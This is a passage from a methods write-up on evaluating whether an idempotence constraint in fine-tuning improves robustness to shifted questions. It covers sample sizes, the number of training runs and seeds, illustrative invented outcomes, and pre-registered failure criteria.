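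The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so the tester should count five typo-filled versions of one question as a single question. A model's results on questions about the same subject can also be correlated. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard with about 12,000 questions. Four of the nine differences were too small for the test to detect reliably, and accounting for correlation within subjects raised this to six.

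If the models sample their answers, averaging several answers per question reduces the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the sample-size formula that includes the number of answers per question. Each result needs a confidence interval, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that they typically report single figures without one.

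### How many training runs

Testing on more questions can't show whether a result depends on one lucky training run. The random seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with different accuracies. If the accuracy of each method varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the tester needs about eight runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. If the standard deviation is 1 point, three or four runs per method are enough.

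The number of runs needed isn't known in advance, so it makes sense to start with five runs of ordinary fine-tuning and use the spread of their results to calculate how many more to do. Using the same seeds across arms can reduce noise by pairing each treated run with an ordinary run that has the same data order. The final confidence interval should be computed by resampling both questions and runs.

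The experiment should also cover at least two model sizes. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that several methods that helped a small Llama model significantly lowered the worst-template score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

### Four possible outcomes

The figures below are invented. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 85% on familiar questions and 70% on shifted ones, a gap of 15 points. Effective robustness is measured against the line with w = 1 described earlier, and all differences are large enough to be reliable.

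| Treated model (familiar/shifted) | Other results | Gap | Change in shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85/76 | All controls at 70 on shifted questions | 9 | +6 | +6 | Supports the hypothesis |
| 85/70 | Lower idempotence error | 15 | 0 | 0 | Counts against it |
| 80/70 | None | 10 | 0 | +8 | Counts against it |
| 85/76 | Voting also at 76, other controls at 70 | 9 | +6 | +6 | Supports it, but shows no advantage over voting |

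In the first case, the constraint has corrected a net 6 of every 30 errors, and neither the extra training nor the extra computation explains the gain. The tester should still check that the gain grows with the severity of the shift and appears on shifts not used in tuning. The stable-error rate is also useful, because if it stays the same while accuracy rises, the constraint has corrected unstable errors but not stable ones, as the theory predicts.

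With 85/70, the second link of the hypothesis holds and the third fails, because training made the answers more stable without making more of them right. The stable-error rate will probably have risen, say from 18% to 27%, because some wrong answers that used to change when the model was reapplied now stay the same. The idempotence error alone would make this result look like a success.

In the 80/70 result, the model is worse on familiar questions and no better on shifted ones, so no mixture of the two makes it the better choice. If half of its users' questions are shifted, its overall accuracy falls from 77.5% to 75%. The result still looks like an improvement on two measures, since the gap shrinks by a third and effective robustness is clearly positive.

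The last result is the hardest to interpret. The constraint has improved the answers, and its advantage over the sham suggests that stability contributed. Yet an ordinary model does equally well with a majority vote over 14 answers. The tester could compare which questions each method corrected, then apply voting to the treated model too. If voting raises its accuracy to 80%, the methods correct partly different errors and are worth combining. If accuracy stays at 76%, the constraint may have taught the model to give its majority answer in a single pass. That would still be useful if the gain survives without test-time updates, since one pass takes much less compute than 14.

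### What would count as failure

The tester should publish the rules for judging the results before training begins. With so many shifts, levels and measures, something will almost certainly improve by chance. The following rules treat 3 points as the smallest gain worth having:

1. If the idempotence error on shifted questions does not fall below that of ordinary fine-tuning, the method has failed at the second link, and the experiment can't test the third. The same applies if it falls only because the model now copies planted wrong drafts.
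2. The hypothesis fails for a kind of shift if the 95% confidence interval for the gain in shifted accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning lies entirely below 3 points.
3. A gain is not evidence for idempotence unless the treated model also beats the sham constraint.
4. The method fails as a remedy if familiar accuracy falls by more than 2 points. Showing that it hasn't takes about 2,900 familiar questions if the models differ on 15% of them.
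5. A gain on typos and layouts supports a claim about typos and layouts only. A general claim needs a gain on at least two of the three main shifts kept for the final test.
6. If the confidence interval includes both zero and 3 points, the result is inconclusive.

With 1,300 questions, an estimated gain of 1 point has an interval from about −1.1 to 3.1, before allowing for differences between training runs, so the result would be inconclusive. With 2,600 questions, the interval narrows to about −0.5 to 2.5, and the same estimate would count as a failure.
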